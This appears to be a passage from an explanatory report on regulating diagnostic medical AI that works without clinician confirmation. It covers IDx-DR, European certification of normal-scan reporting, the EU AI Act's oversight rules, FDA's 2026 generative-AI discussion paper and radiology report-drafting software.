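A clinician becomes involved again after a positive result. Under the label's instructions, the clinic refers the patient immediately to an eye specialist, who can identify a false alarm before starting treatment. If the software cannot produce a result, the clinic must test the patient again or refer them. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people whose images were too poor for the software to produce a result had more than mild retinopathy, so treating "no result" as a negative would have been dangerous.

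Nobody checks a negative result in the same way. FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could find what the first one missed. That is plausible for milder disease, but a later test helps mainly because the disease may have become more visible. An immediate second test would add little. When operators photographed 24 people ten times each, the software gave 23 of them the same answer every time.

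FDA also expected annual eye examinations to catch some of the patients IDx-DR missed. This is a weak safeguard for the patients IDx-DR is supposed to help most, because they skip those examinations. A reassuring result could give them another reason to stay away. Even so, a test that finds 87 percent of cases is better for them than no test.

A specialist would also look for other diseases, but IDx-DR checks only for diabetic eye disease and is labeled accordingly. In the trial, it did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. These were not errors, but a clinic that treated a negative result as a complete eye examination would leave those patients without care.

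### Normal scans in Europe

European regulators have gone further in radiology. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification since 2022 to report chest X-rays on which it finds no abnormality. It sends the rest to a radiologist. In September 2026 Vara, which makes the software used in the German PRAIM study, received certification for software that reports normal screening mammograms.

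This use differs from IDx-DR's because the patient would otherwise have had a radiologist. PRAIM gives an idea of what might be lost by removing that radiologist. Radiologists in the control group needlessly recalled about 45 women for every cancer they found among mammograms the software classed as normal, compared with about 5 across all the group's mammograms.

Suppose a programme screened a million women and the software reported 57 percent of the mammograms as normal, the share it tagged in PRAIM. At the control group's rates, the screening would miss about 130 cancers that a radiologist would have found and spare about 6,000 women a needless recall. Radiologists could use the time saved to examine suspicious mammograms more closely, which might offset some of the missed cancers. These are rough estimates, because PRAIM did not assign women at random and the certified version may perform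 differently.

The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach to human oversight. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

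Under the article, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. It does not require a doctor to confirm each diagnosis, so a hospital could probably oversee autonomous reporting by auditing samples and suspending the software if it found a problem. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, given that physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed planted errors. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for makers of medical devices until August 2, 2028.

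### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

IDx-DR answers one question about one disease. A generative system might take a patient's history, suggest several diagnoses and order tests, and no trial could cover everything it might be asked. On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, with 26 questions for the public. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a two-axis grid.

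One axis measures how independently a device acts, on four levels. A device at the first level gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a heart disease risk score. A device at the second level gives information that directs action, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department. A device at the third level acts under a clinician's supervision, and one at the fourth acts fully autonomously.

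The other axis measures the harm from relying on a wrong output. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

IDx-DR, though not generative, shows that the grid's first axis measures something different from clinician confirmation. FDA authorised it to work without a physician's help, but it would probably count on the grid as information that directs action, because a physician still makes the referral. A device can therefore rank below "supervised action" even if nobody checks its diagnosis.

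FDA proposes to assess generative devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with examinations followed by supervised practice. A device would first undergo benchmark tests covering up to ten elements, including clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies and acknowledgement of uncertainty. The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. FDA lists five methods: tests on past patients' data, "shadow deployment", conversations with actors playing patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and prospective studies. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic but its output does not affect care. FDA says some devices might not need a prospective study.

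### How the paper credits supervision

Supervision lowers a device's risk rating in the grid. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the grid resembles the usual assessment of device risk, which considers both the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm.

That is reasonable if supervisors catch enough errors without introducing too many of their own. But most of FDA's methods for confirming performance would not measure this. Shadow deployment hides the output from the people who would supervise it. Tests on past data measure the device alone unless a clinician also takes part. Clinicians who grade outputs are looking for errors, which is easier than noticing them during a busy clinic. A prospective study could measure how supervisors respond, but only if it was designed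 to separate the cases in which the device was wrong.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether devices for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an output's reliability. FDA also asks about devices that generalists use in place of specialists, and says that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The same reasoning should apply when a clinician has no time to check the output.

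FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including regular clinician reviews of sample outputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, strongly supports this because premarket studies are expensive and test only one version of a product. Lenz observes that FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

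Reviewing a sample of reports is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose a device misses a serious finding in one of every 1,000 reports. If clinicians reviewed 500 reports, there would be a 61 percent chance that none contained this error. If one did, the clinicians could still overlook it.

### Legal objections and comments

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. It states that it proposes no policy changes and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could be years away and that nobody knows how the grid would map onto classes I to III. A supervised device would not automatically belong in class II.

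Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors and FDA regulates products, and testing whether software is competent to practise could blur that division. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals mostly fit existing processes but that the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new powers.

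FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the word "competency," saying that passing a set of tests should not imply that software has general, human-like ability. It wanted FDA to test specific tasks instead. It also warned that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage makers to design products around the categories instead of the risks.

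The Chamber also wants the harm axis to reflect whether a human reviews the output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that reviewer is. Qualifications are relevant, but the first axis already accounts for supervision. Counting the reviewer on both axes could make a device look much safer without any evidence that the reviewer catches its errors. The provider groups in Vaidya's report would instead place responsibility on developers, who would then have more reason to find out how well review works.

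### Software that drafts radiology reports

Report-drafting software falls between an adjunctive device and an autonomous one, because it writes the conclusions but a radiologist must sign them. In 2026, FDA gave breakthrough designations to report-drafting products from Aidoc and Harrison.ai. The designation gives a maker more contact with FDA and priority review. It does not permit the maker to sell the product, and FDA must still find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

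FDA has little precedent for judging diagnostic AI that acts without clinician confirmation. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. But Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational system with a fixed protocol inside it, so its clearance gives little indication of how FDA would judge software that interprets scans itself.

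A radiologist's signature on a report does not show how much the radiologist checked. The software is plainly an aid if radiologists rewrite a third of its draft reports, but if they sign 98 percent unchanged, most patients receive the software's own diagnosis, regardless of how it is labeled. The experiments on editing drafts do not establish how many errors radiologists remove.

FDA could therefore ask makers to report the accuracy of both the unedited drafts, as they would for an autonomous device, and the signed reports. Together, these results would show what the radiologist contributed and whether the drafts were safe enough for a radiologist who had stopped reading them closely.

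### Which tasks need a clinician

The case for removing the clinician is strongest where the alternative is no test, as it is for many people with diabetes. It is also strong where clinicians introduce more errors than they correct, as the pathologists in Guo and colleagues' study did with an accurate AI. A maker that cannot rely on a clinician's review also has to prove that the software is good enough by itself, and responsibility for a wrong result is clearer.

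IDx-DR had other advantages that many diagnostic products lack. It screens for one slowly developing disease, it can reject a poor photograph, and a specialist examines everyone it flags before treatment begins. If a program wrongly ruled out a stroke, however, the patient could be permanently disabled before anyone repeated the test.

A clinician is also more valuable when a scan can reveal many diseases. A chest X-ray taken for a cough may show a broken rib or a misplaced tube, so software can safely report it as normal only if it recognises every abnormality that matters. Clinicians may know something that the image does not show, such as a new symptom. They can also notice when a hospital starts using the software on the wrong patients. An unnoticed software fault could affect every hospital that uses the product.

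The few studies that compared AI alone with AI plus a clinician also suggest that the benefit of clinician review depends on the task. Review added almost nothing for tiny bowel polyps, but in Swedish breast screening, AI plus a clinician found more cancers than AI alone.
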